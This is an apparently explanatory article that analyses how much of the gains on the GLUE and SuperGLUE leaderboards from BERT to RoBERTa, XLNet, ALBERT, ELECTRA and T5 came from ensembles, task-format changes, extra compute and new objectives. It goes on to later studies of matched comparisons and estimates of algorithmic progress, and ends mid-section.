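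SuperGLUE started with more room for improvement, as the organisers' BERT-based baseline scored 71.5 and the human estimate was 89.8. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists RoBERTa at 84.6 and Google's T5 at 89.3 in 2019. If those figures are right, most of the gap closed within months. In early January 2021, VentureBeat reported that two systems had passed the human estimate: Microsoft's DeBERTa and a Google entry named T5 + Meena. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with T5's 11 billion. Microsoft wrote that the model was nowhere near human-level understanding of language, and Bowman told VentureBeat that SuperGLUE could detect little further progress.

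Entries continued until 2022. Wuhan University announced that Vega v1, a model it developed with the Chinese company JD.com, had taken first place on GLUE with 91.3. Its successor, Vega v2, led SuperGLUE with the same score on 8 October 2022. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) listed the next four entries at 91.2, 90.9, 90.6 and 90.4. The last was Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for Vega v2.

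Vega v2 scored 1.5 points above the human estimate. About 1.1 of those points come from MultiRC, the task of answering questions with several right answers, when each task's metrics are averaged as the leaderboard does. The human estimate for MultiRC is low. Humans still scored higher on three of the eight tasks: comparing word senses, resolving pronouns, and identifying causes and effects. Researchers have used other tests to study whether a score above a human estimate means that a system understands what it reads.

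### What an ensemble entry adds

Aßenmacher and Heumann compared XLNet's lead over BERT-large in two ways. The lead is 7.9 points on the official GLUE leaderboard (88.4 against 80.5), but 3.4 points on single-model development scores with WNLI left out. Their figures for the later models also show smaller leads on the second measure. The table gives leads over BERT-large in GLUE points, together with their data and compute estimates.

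| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Lead on leaderboard | Lead on development sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 13GB | 3.8 or 9.0 | – | – |
| XLNet | 340 million | 126GB | 44.8 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa | 360 million | 160GB | no estimate | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| ALBERT | 233 million | 16GB | no estimate | 8.9 | 5.9 |

One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The estimates are rough because Aßenmacher and Heumann multiplied the hardware's peak speed by the training time and assumed that the processors ran at a third of that peak. BERT-large has two estimates because Devlin and colleagues did not specify which generation of Google's processors they used.

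The XLNet compute estimate assumes 2.5 days of training, but the model that Yang and colleagues retrained with larger batches took 5.5 days on the same number of processors, or about 99 petaflop/s-days by the same formula. The 16GB listed for ALBERT excludes the additional text that its leaderboard models trained on. The task scores that Liu and colleagues reported for RoBERTa give a development-set lead of 4.9 instead of 5.2.

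The gap between 7.9 and 3.4, which Aßenmacher and Heumann took as an impression of how much ensembling might contribute, overstates its effect because only the first average includes WNLI. XLNet's entry scored 90.4 on WNLI and BERT's scored 65.1, which adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average. On the other eight tasks, XLNet's official lead averages 5.7 points. Leaving out WNLI therefore explains about half of the gap, and the rest comes from ensembling and other differences, such as changes to the task format and extra labelled data.

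More direct evidence on ensembling comes from question answering, where teams published scores for both single models and ensembles. Devlin and colleagues combined seven BERT models, which differed in their pretraining checkpoint and random starting values, and raised F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set from 91.8 to 93.2. For ALBERT, ensembling added 1.3 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 2.9 on RACE. The gain on RACE was almost as large as the 3.3 points by which a single ALBERT beat a single RoBERTa.

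Averaging helps because separately trained models make partly different mistakes, so the others can correct one model's wrong answer. A team can also choose which models to include. For ALBERT's ensembles, Lan and colleagues considered between 6 and 17 saved models per task, taken from different points in training and with either 12 or 24 layers, and chose among them by development score. With enough processors, another team could do the same with an older model.

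Some SQuAD entries also used additional labelled data. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before SQuAD 1.1, but the extra training added only 0.1 to 0.4 points. XLNet's 89.1 on SQuAD 2.0 depended on extra question-answering data, while RoBERTa's 89.8 did not.

### From BERT-large to RoBERTa, task by task

RoBERTa's official GLUE score is 8.0 points above BERT-large's. The nine tasks have equal weight, so each contributes one ninth of its gain to that total. Nangia and Bowman reported BERT's complete test scores, which average to its official score of 80.5. Liu and colleagues reported only one of the two metrics for three tasks, so the table gives those tasks' combined contribution, calculated by subtracting the other six tasks' contributions from the total.

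| Task | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Gain | Contribution to GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 65.1 | 89.0 | 23.9 | 2.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 70.1 | 88.2 | 18.1 | 2.0 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 60.5 | 67.8 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 92.7 | 98.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| MNLI (entailment), mean of both test sets | 86.3 | 90.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.9 | 96.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
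| MRPC, QQP and STS-B together | – | – | – | 1.1 |
| Total | 80.5 | 88.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

WNLI, RTE and QNLI account for 5.4 of the 8.0 points between BERT's and RoBERTa's average GLUE scores. On all three, RoBERTa's team also set up the task or fine-tuned the model differently than BERT's team did.

#### WNLI

GLUE presents each pronoun puzzle as a pair of sentences, and the system decides whether the second, which replaces the pronoun with a name, follows from the first. Until May 2019, no system on the leaderboard, including BERT at 65.1, had beaten the score for always giving the more common answer. Many teams submitted that answer for every item.

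Liu and colleagues changed the task in three steps:

1. They took the version of the data from SuperGLUE, which marks the pronoun and the phrase it may refer to.
2. They ran a standard language-processing program over each sentence to extract other noun phrases as rival candidates.
3. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to score the right phrase above each rival, with a loss function that Vid Kocijan and colleagues had published earlier that year.

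In one SuperGLUE example, Mark lies to Pete about himself, Pete puts the lies in his book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." Under the new scheme, the model learns to score "Mark" above "Pete" as the meaning of "He", instead of learning a yes/no label for a whole sentence pair. The scheme can use only training examples that name the right phrase, so the team had to discard more than half of the training data, but the model still did far better than with yes/no labels.

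MT-DNN's ensemble, which builds on BERT, also scored 89.0, so the improvement did not depend on RoBERTa's pretraining. With 146 test items, the rise from 65.1 to 89.0 amounts to 35 more correct answers, which make up a third of RoBERTa's total lead over BERT.

WNLI scores determined when models passed GLUE's human estimate of 87.1. If MT-DNN had scored 65.1 on WNLI, its total would have been 84.9. The same substitution gives 85.6 for XLNet, 85.8 for RoBERTa and 86.4 for ALBERT, all below the human estimate.

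#### QNLI

BERT judged each pair of question and sentence separately. MT-DNN, XLNet and RoBERTa compared the candidate sentences for each question with one another and marked only one as correct. This is much easier, because a system with low confidence in every candidate can still choose the most likely one. Liu and colleagues wrote that this approach significantly simplifies the task and that its results are not directly comparable with BERT's.

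They therefore also tested RoBERTa in the original format on the development set, where it scored 94.7 and BERT scored 92.3. That like-for-like gain is 2.4 points, compared with 6.2 on the leaderboard. Part of the remaining difference comes from the QNLI test set, which the GLUE organisers replaced in 2019. BERT-large scored 1.6 points higher on the new set, but the 92.7 in the table is its score on the old one, while RoBERTa's entry came after the change.

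#### RTE

BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, than on MNLI, a similar entailment task with 393,000. For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa first on MNLI and then on the small task, and the StructBERT team did the same with their model. Yang and colleagues trained XLNet jointly on the four largest GLUE tasks before fine-tuning it on the small ones.

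Labels from other tasks helped BERT a great deal on RTE. The MT-DNN version of May 2019 scored 85.1, 15 points above BERT-large, and Nangia and Bowman suggested that joint training on MNLI was the reason. RoBERTa seems to have needed the extra labels less. Fine-tuned only on RTE's own training examples and without an ensemble, it scored 86.6 on the development set, against 70.4 for BERT. Most of RoBERTa's gain on RTE therefore did not depend on extra labels, whereas the gain on WNLI came from the new format.

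#### Overlapping gains

MT-DNN's ensemble, built on BERT, scored 87.6, which is 7.1 points above BERT-large's own entry and 0.9 below RoBERTa's. Joint fine-tuning, easier task formats and ensembling were therefore enough to produce most of the rise from BERT to RoBERTa without a new pretraining run. But RoBERTa beat BERT by 4.9 points on the development sets, comparing single models and excluding WNLI, without using any of the three. The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them up would count some points twice. The overlap is clearest on RTE, where a team could get past 85 with either labels from other tasks or better pretraining.

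RoBERTa's gain on CoLA is the easiest to attribute. It is 7.3 points on the test set and 7.4 for single models on the development set. Liu and colleagues changed neither the task's format nor its labelled data, so the gain must come mainly from pretraining. Identifying which of RoBERTa's changes produced it requires training runs that hold text or computation equal.

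## Experiments that hold data or compute equal

A matched comparison holds one or more factors, such as training text, number of steps or processor hours, equal between two systems, which leaves fewer explanations for a gap in score. The RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT papers all included such comparisons in 2019, but none held everything equal. Unless noted, the scores below come from single models on development sets, so ensembles and easier task formats don't affect them.

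### RoBERTa's gains, step by step

Liu and colleagues changed BERT-large into RoBERTa in four steps and evaluated the model after each one. Every model in the table has BERT-large's depth and width.

| Model | Text | Steps × batch size | Sequences, BERT = 1 | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | books and Wikipedia | 1 million × 256 | 1 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| New recipe | books and Wikipedia | 100,000 × 8,192 | 3.2 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
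| Ten times the text | 160GB | 100,000 × 8,192 | 3.2 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Longer training | 160GB | 300,000 × 8,192 | 9.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Still longer training | 160GB | 500,000 × 8,192 | 16 | 89.4 | 90.2 |

Of the 7.6-point rise in F1 on SQuAD 2.0, 5.5 points came at the first stage, before Liu and colleagues added any text. Training on ten times as much text added 0.4 points, and training for five times as many steps added another 1.7. MNLI showed the same pattern, with gains of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.9 points.

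The first step held the text equal but not the compute. BERT trained on 256 million sequences and the first RoBERTa run on 819 million, 3.2 times as many. The gap is wider in tokens, because BERT spent nine tenths of its steps on sequences of 128 tokens, while RoBERTa always used up to 512. BERT therefore saw about 43 billion tokens, the first RoBERTa run 419 billion (10 times as many) and the last 2.1 trillion (49 times). Clark and colleagues estimated that the first and last RoBERTa runs took only 3.4 and 17 times as many operations as BERT, but those ratios roughly match the ratios of sequence counts, so the estimates probably treat all of BERT's sequences as full length. The 5.5 points therefore reflect both better settings and much more training.

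### The separate changes at base size

Liu and colleagues tested most of their changes one at a time on a smaller model with BERT-base's architecture, trained only on books and Wikipedia.

| Base-size model | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base as published | 76.3 | 84.3 | 64.3 |
| Reimplementation, fixed choice of hidden words | 78.3 | 84.3 | – |
| New choice of hidden words each time | 78.7 | 84.0 | 64.2 |
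| Also without next-sentence prediction | 79.1 | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Same, with each input from a single document | 79.7 | 84.7 | 65.6 |

The largest gain on SQuAD 2.0 was 2.0 points, and it came from rebuilding BERT without deliberately changing its method. RoBERTa's team had tuned the learning rate and a constant in the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and had trained on full-length sequences from the start. Choosing the hidden words afresh added 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 but lost 0.3 on MNLI. Dropping next-sentence prediction added between 0.4 and 1.0 points on SQuAD 2.0. RoBERTa uses the slightly weaker of the two input formats without that objective, because the stronger format's single-document inputs vary in length, which makes comparisons awkward.

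Liu and colleagues tested batch size while holding the number of passes through the text equal. With batches of 256, 2,000 and 8,000 sequences, MNLI accuracy was 84.7%, 85.2% and 84.6%. The batch size they chose for RoBERTa, 8,000, thus did not improve accuracy on its own.

Together these changes raised the base model's SQuAD 2.0 score by 2.8 points, from 76.3 to 79.1, while the large model gained 5.5. The remaining difference most likely comes from the extra sequences in the large run. Training a large model for 31,000 steps with batches of 8,192 would have tested this by matching the number of sequences BERT processed, but the published steps do not include such a run.

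### BERT with more training

Two other teams retrained BERT-large as a baseline for their own models, and their results support the same explanation. Lan and colleagues trained theirs on books and Wikipedia. It scored 85.0 on SQuAD 2.0 after training on twice as many sequences as the original, and 86.9 after 6.4 times as many. Clark and colleagues trained theirs on XLNet's larger collection of text, with about 3.7 times as many operations as the original, and it scored 87.5.

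Both baselines score 3 to 6 points above the published 81.8, although neither is an exact copy of BERT. Lan and colleagues, for example, used a different optimiser and hid short phrases as well as single words. Counting Liu and colleagues, three teams had now found that BERT's design could do much better than the published model. If a newer model had beaten only the published BERT, its lead was therefore weaker evidence of an improvement than the margin suggested.

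### XLNet on equal text

Yang and colleagues ran two comparisons to defend XLNet's objective, one on BERT's text and one at RoBERTa's scale.

XLNet's developers trained a large XLNet on BERT's training data, books and Wikipedia, with BERT's settings. It scored 87.8 on SQuAD 2.0, 6.0 points above the published BERT-large. They also compared it with the best of three BERT variants: the original, one that hides whole words instead of pieces of words, and one without next-sentence prediction. The best variant scored 85.5, reducing XLNet's lead to 2.3 points. XLNet also led the best variant on the other ten benchmarks they tried, by margins ranging from 0.4 points on SST-2 and QQP to 7.2 on RTE.

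Taking the best of three BERT variants favors BERT, but the comparison is uneven in other ways. Yang and colleagues always pretrained XLNet on sequences of 512 tokens, so it may have processed about three times as many tokens as the original BERT. XLNet's second stream of attention also adds computation to every step. The BERT variants also weren't trained with RoBERTa's recipe. RoBERTa's first run, on the same books and Wikipedia, came within 0.5 points of XLNet on SQuAD 2.0 and beat it on MNLI, 89.0 to 88.4, though it trained on 3.2 times as many sequences.

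The second comparison is between RoBERTa and the XLNet that Yang and colleagues retrained on all of XLNet's text with RoBERTa's settings. XLNet beat RoBERTa on the RACE test set, 85.4 to 83.2, and on SQuAD 2.0, 90.6 to 89.4. Its average lead on eight GLUE tasks was only about 0.2 points, and it trailed on RTE and MRPC. XLNet's advantage was mostly in reading comprehension, where the texts are long, and Yang and colleagues thought it might come from the parts that XLNet took from Transformer-XL. The two models were still trained on different web and news text, and Clark and colleagues estimated that XLNet used about a fifth more compute.

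Yang and colleagues also ran an ablation study of XLNet. They used 12-layer models with BERT-base's settings, trained only on books and Wikipedia. Each score is the median of five runs.

| Base-size model | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.3 | 64.3 | 84.3 |
| Transformer-XL parts with BERT's objective | 79.6 | 65.0 | 84.9 |
| XLNet | 81.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 |
| XLNet without memory of the previous segment | 80.2 | 65.6 | 85.3 |
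| XLNet with next-sentence prediction added | 79.8 | 66.8 | 85.3 |

On SQuAD 2.0, running BERT's objective on XLNet's architecture produced 3.3 of XLNet's 4.7-point gain over BERT. Predicting words in random order, Yang and colleagues' main idea, accounts for at most the remaining 1.4 points. On RACE, the objective contributed more than the architecture, 1.6 points compared with 0.7.

The base model that Liu and colleagues trained is a stricter baseline because it used the same text and a comparable number of sequences. With BERT's plain architecture, it scored between 79.1 and 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0, about the same as the Transformer-XL version. XLNet beats it by 1.3 to 1.9 points on SQuAD 2.0, about 1 on MNLI and 1 to 2 on RACE. These margins are probably the best available estimate of the gain from XLNet's method, which is real but well below the 6 points that the published scores suggest.

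### ALBERT on equal time

Lan and colleagues compared ALBERT-xxlarge with BERT-large, both pretrained on books and Wikipedia, first for the same number of steps and then for roughly the same training time. The average in the last row covers both versions of SQuAD (each scored as the mean of F1 and exact match), MNLI, SST-2 and RACE.

| | BERT-large, 125,000 steps | BERT-large, 400,000 steps (34 hours) | ALBERT-xxlarge, 125,000 steps (32 hours) |
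|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 85.0 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | 86.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| SST-2 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| RACE | 73.9 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Average | 85.2 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

ALBERT's average lead over BERT on five benchmarks was 3.5 points when both trained for the same number of steps, and 1.5 points when both trained for the same amount of time. Two thirds of the 1.5-point lead came from RACE. On the other four benchmarks ALBERT led by an average of about 0.7 points, and the two models tied on MNLI.

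ALBERT-xxlarge also used more compute than BERT-large in the same training time. It does about eight times as many multiplications per token, so even with fewer steps it did roughly 2.5 times as many in total. BERT-large would have needed about a million steps to match that, and its scores were still rising at 400,000. Someone who pays for processors by the hour may care only about the time, but equal time gives ALBERT an advantage in a test of its ideas.

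Sharing parameters between layers did not raise accuracy. An ALBERT model with the same depth and width as BERT-large averaged 82.4 after 125,000 steps, 2.8 points below BERT-large. At base size, a network with separate parameters for each layer scored 81.6, and one with shared parameters scored 80.1. ALBERT's gain came from using the saved memory for a much wider network.

The sentence-order objective helped. Lan and colleagues trained three base-size ALBERTs that differed only in their sentence objective. The average benchmark score was 79.0 with no sentence objective, 79.2 with BERT's next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with sentence ordering. The largest gain was on RACE, from 61.7 to 64.0. On SQuAD 2.0, next-sentence prediction did worse than no sentence objective, 77.2 against 78.1.

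Yang and colleagues left ALBERT out of their comparisons. They wrote that its longer vectors require so much more computation that it would be hard to draw scientific conclusions from scores alone.

### ELECTRA: a new objective with everything else equal

Clark and colleagues ran one of the cleanest tests of a pretraining objective from this period. Their model, ELECTRA, learns from every token instead of BERT's 15 percent, using two networks:

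1. A small network, the generator, fills the hidden positions with plausible words, as BERT would. It might turn "he bought a gallon of milk" into "he drank a gallon of milk".
2. The main network receives the altered sentence and estimates, for every token, whether it is original or a replacement. If the generator happens to restore the right word, that token counts as original.
3. After pretraining, the researchers discard the generator and fine-tune the main network.

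*ELECTRA: Pre-training Text Encoders as Discriminators Rather Than Generators* compares a BERT-large and an ELECTRA-large of the same size, trained on the same text with the same number of operations. BERT averaged 87.2 on eight GLUE tasks and ELECTRA 89.0. On SQuAD 2.0 the scores were 87.5 and 89.6. The original BERT-large had averaged 84.0 on the same GLUE tasks, so 3.2 points of ELECTRA's 5.0-point gain over it came from retraining BERT with more text and compute, and 1.8 came from ELECTRA's training objective. RTE, GLUE's second-smallest task, accounted for half of those 1.8 points.

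Even here the baseline may have been too weak. Clark and colleagues were surprised that their BERT did notably worse than the 100,000-step RoBERTa run, which used slightly less compute and averaged 87.9. They suggested that more tuning or RoBERTa's training text might have helped their models. ELECTRA's lead over the RoBERTa run is 1.1 points.

ELECTRA's advantage over BERT was larger in small models, at 4.8 GLUE points with 14 million parameters and 2.9 with 110 million. To find its source, Clark and colleagues trained base-size variants intermediate between BERT, which scored 82.2, and ELECTRA, which scored 85.0. Replacing BERT's mask marker with generated words, while still predicting only the hidden words, gave 82.4. An ELECTRA that learned from only the 15 percent of positions that had been altered also scored 82.4. Predicting the identity of every token gave 84.3. Most of the gain came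 from learning at every position, and very little from removing the marker.

### T5: changing one choice at a time

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the most systematic study of the period, introduced Google's T5. T5 has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the answer as text. The researchers started from a baseline with 220 million parameters, pretrained on about 34 billion tokens of filtered web text, and varied one choice at a time. The table shows a selection of these experiments.

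| Change from the baseline | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| None (fills in missing spans of words) | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| Objective: BERT's masking, restoring the whole text | 83.0 | 69.9 |
| Objective: predicting the second part of a text from the first | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| Objective: putting shuffled words back in order | 73.2 | 58.5 |
| Text: books and Wikipedia only (20GB instead of 745GB) | 83.7 | 73.2 |
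| Text: unfiltered web pages (6.1TB) | 81.5 | 68.0 |
| Compute: four times the steps | 85.3 | 74.7 |
| Compute: twice the size and twice the steps | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Compute: four times the size | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Compute: ensemble of four models | 84.8 | 71.7 |

Filling in missing words clearly beat the other two kinds of objective, but variations on it made little difference. Hiding 10, 15 or 25 percent of the tokens gave GLUE scores between 82.8 and 83.3, and hiding spans of two to ten tokens gave 82.9 to 83.5. The researchers concluded that more objectives of this type might not bring significant gains. By contrast, using four times the compute for more training steps or a larger model added 2 to 3 points on GLUE and 3 to 7 on SuperGLUE.

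The kind of text mattered more than the amount. With the number of training tokens fixed, a model trained on books and Wikipedia scored higher on SuperGLUE than one trained on a collection 37 times as large. Nearly all of the gain came from the exact-match score on one task, MultiRC, which rose from 25.8 to 50.9. MultiRC and the book collection both draw heavily on fiction. Lan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a base-size ALBERT with the additional text used for XLNet and RoBERTa. Its sentiment accuracy rose from 90.3 to 92.8, while its score on SQuAD 2.0, which uses Wikipedia paragraphs, fell from 80.0 to 79.1.

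Repeating the same text many times can also lower benchmark scores. The T5 researchers cut their collection to ever smaller pieces and kept the total training constant. Repeating a piece 64 times lowered the GLUE score by only 0.4 points, but repeating it 1,024 times lowered it by 3.7. RoBERTa's first run made more than 100 passes over BERT's text, and its longest would have made more than 500 without the extra text. Liu and colleagues tested the extra text only at the shorter training length, so it probably contributed more to the final model than the 0.4-point gain they measured, and some of the 1.7 points credited to longer training may have depended on it.

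The study is a limited guide to BERT's successors because its models are base-size and have a different structure, and because varying one choice at a time can miss combinations that work well together.

### Differences between identical runs

Pretraining starts from random parameters and goes through the text in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. A small gain in a matched comparison may therefore be due to chance. In the T5 study, the standard deviation between runs was below 1 percent of the score for most tasks, which could still mean nearly 0.8 points on a score of 80. It was much higher for a few small tasks. On CB, a SuperGLUE task with only 56 validation examples, the average F1 was 91.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2.

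Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, studied this variation by pretraining BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and text orders. They fine-tuned each model five times per GLUE task. On most tasks the published BERT-base scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat them all on QQP and trailed them all on both versions of SQuAD. The copies had trained for two million steps on full-length sequences, so the SQuAD result fits the other evidence that BERT stopped training too early. The QQP result is harder to explain. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original exactly with one or two million steps, and they suggested that chance and differences in set-up may both have contributed to the discrepancies.

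They also proposed a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for deciding whether a difference between two recipes is more than chance. It works on a set of models from one recipe and a test set:

1. Draw as many models as there are in the set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a test set of the original size in the same way.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn models on the drawn items.
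4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the averages shows how far the result depends on which runs and which test items happened to be available.

To compare two recipes, a researcher does the same with the difference between their averages. This is difficult in practice because it takes several pretraining runs of at least one recipe, and each of the 25 models took about 1,700 processor-hours. Clark and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned one pretrained model ten times and reported the median, which evens out luck in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

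Gains of a few tenths of a point, such as the 0.4 RoBERTa gained from a fresh choice of hidden words or the 0.4 it gained from ten times the text, could plausibly be due to chance. The extra text raised scores on all four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues listed, but all four scores depend on the same pretraining run, so they do not independently confirm the gain. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 5.5-point gain on SQuAD 2.0 or the 3 to 6 points that two other teams gained by training BERT for longer.

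### Shared training data in 2025

ModernBERT, released in December 2024, redesigned BERT mainly for speed. Its developers reported better scores than DeBERTaV3, an older Microsoft model that uses ELECTRA's objective, but did not disclose their training data, so the comparison could not separate the effect of design from that of data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, held the data equal by training a base-size ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens of French text used for two existing French models, one with RoBERTa's design and one with DeBERTaV3's. They averaged scores over five fine-tuning seeds.

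| Task | RoBERTa design | ModernBERT | DeBERTaV3 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text (F1) | 91.99 | 92.03 | 93.40 |
| Question answering (F1) | 80.39 | 81.34 | 83.04 |
| Question answering (exact match) | 61.35 | 61.47 | 64.29 |
| Classifying product reviews | 95.07 | 95.18 | 95.63 |
| Spotting paraphrases | 92.00 | 92.79 | 93.06 |
| Entailment | 81.75 | 83.28 | 84.82 |

The older DeBERTaV3 design scored highest on every task, reversing the ranking that ModernBERT's developers had reported. Its 0.27-point lead on paraphrase identification is smaller than the variation between seeds, but its leads on question answering and entailment are well above that variation. ModernBERT beat the RoBERTa design on every task, though by only a few hundredths of a point on named-entity recognition.

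Antoun and colleagues held the text equal but not the amount of training or the processor time. ModernBERT trained on a trillion tokens, more than three passes through the collection, while the DeBERTaV3 model made a single pass. ModernBERT still needed only about 1,300 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, compared with about 2,700 for the DeBERTaV3 model, so it processed each token more than seven times as fast. Much of that speed comes from software optimisations that nobody had yet added to DeBERTa. The experiment therefore shows that the DeBERTaV3 design learned more from a given text. It does not show which design would do better with equal hours, since ModernBERT's question-answering scores were still rising slowly when its training ended.

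Better text made little difference. Antoun and colleagues trained a second ModernBERT on a carefully filtered French collection with more than three times as many distinct tokens. It reached its plateau sooner but ended with lower scores on finding names, question-answering F1, reviews and paraphrases. It scored higher only on exact match, by 0.6 points, and entailment, by 0.4. The researchers suggested that either such models gain little from more data beyond a certain point or the French benchmarks are too close to saturation to show an improvement, but their experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

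*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used the matched design to compare BERT's objective of filling in hidden words with GPT's of predicting the next one. Its Ettin models come in pairs, from 17 million to one billion parameters, with the same layers, training recipe and text (up to two trillion tokens) within each pair. The two models in a pair differ only in their objective and the direction of attention that goes with it.

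BERT's objective, predicting hidden words, worked clearly better for classification. On MNLI, a hidden-word model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while a next-word model with 400 million scored 88.2. The T5 study had also found that filling in missing words prepares a model for GLUE better than next-word prediction does. Next-word models did better on most tasks that require generating text or recalling facts. The size of BERT's advantage therefore depended on the benchmarks of 2018 and 2019, which mostly tested classification and finding answers in a passage.

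Weller and colleagues also tried to convert each kind of model into the other by continuing pretraining with the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens, but this did not close the gap. On MNLI, a 400-million-parameter model trained only on hidden words still beat a converted billion-parameter next-word model. A study from the same year by Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and others had found instead that starting with next-word prediction and then switching to hidden words was better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues think the results differ because those models had trained on only 100 billion tokens. A next-word model learns from every token, they argue, so it gets more out of a small amount of text, but this advantage shrinks as training continues.

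## How much of the gain in training efficiency came from a few innovations

Matched comparisons such as ELECTRA's measure a better method's lead in benchmark points, which are hard to compare between benchmarks and even harder to add up over a decade. Researchers studying longer periods therefore tend to ask how much compute the older method would have needed to do as well as the newer one.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method reaches that level with compute C and the new one reaches it with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 4. The gain can be the same for every training run, or it can rise with C, so that the invention helps teams with larger compute budgets more.

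In most of this research, performance means loss on text that the model has not trained on. This loss is the average of −log p, as in BERT's pretraining, except that the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and of its training text:

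L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants. To account for progress, the team multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model with the same actual N and D. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the sum of the two growth rates is the rate at which better methods increase effective compute. The team tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

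In the published version, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 22 months. The figure of 22,000 comes from extending the median halving time across the variants, 7.5 months, over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. That gives 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Among models that matched Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, the compute required had halved only every 11.7 months. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the nine years, so even a 22,000-fold gain would make better methods the smaller contributor.

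The transformer is the only innovation with its own term in the formula. Ho and colleagues estimated that it improved training efficiency by a factor of 9.6 (interval 4.3 to 34.5), about 23 percent of the total gain on a log scale. The formula models the rest only by date, so it can't attribute that gain to particular innovations.

### Two objections to the fitted trend

The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objected that methods differ, and that a laboratory chooses how much compute to use after learning from small experiments how good its methods are. The fit then cannot separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more text. It underestimates progress if the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text, because it attributes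 too much of the gain to the text, and overestimates progress if good methods let a laboratory get the best results with less text. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between method quality and text size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

Whitfill suspected that the actual error was an overestimate. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is a fraction with β in the denominator, so this alone would overstate the yearly rate by a factor of about nine. That is a drastic correction, because the rate sits in an exponent: a halving time of eight months would become six years, and 22,000 would shrink to about 3. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, since the two values of β may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had put the difference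 down to the scale of the models in their data. But Anson Ho took the point seriously in 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, objected that a fitted trend doesn't measure the effect of particular inventions or allow for gains that change with scale. They distinguished compute-independent advances, which reduce the compute needed by a similar factor at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated that it improved efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50, using the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues had published for translation.

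Sanderson and colleagues ran their own experiments on small GPT-2-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, equivalent to losing nearly half the compute. In the larger model it almost broke even, at 0.96. This fits the idea that its benefit depends on compute, though it didn't improve efficiency at either size. The results fit less well for the changes classed as compute-independent, since three of them together had a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to settle how these gains depend on scale.

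### Changing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contributions of individual innovations. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

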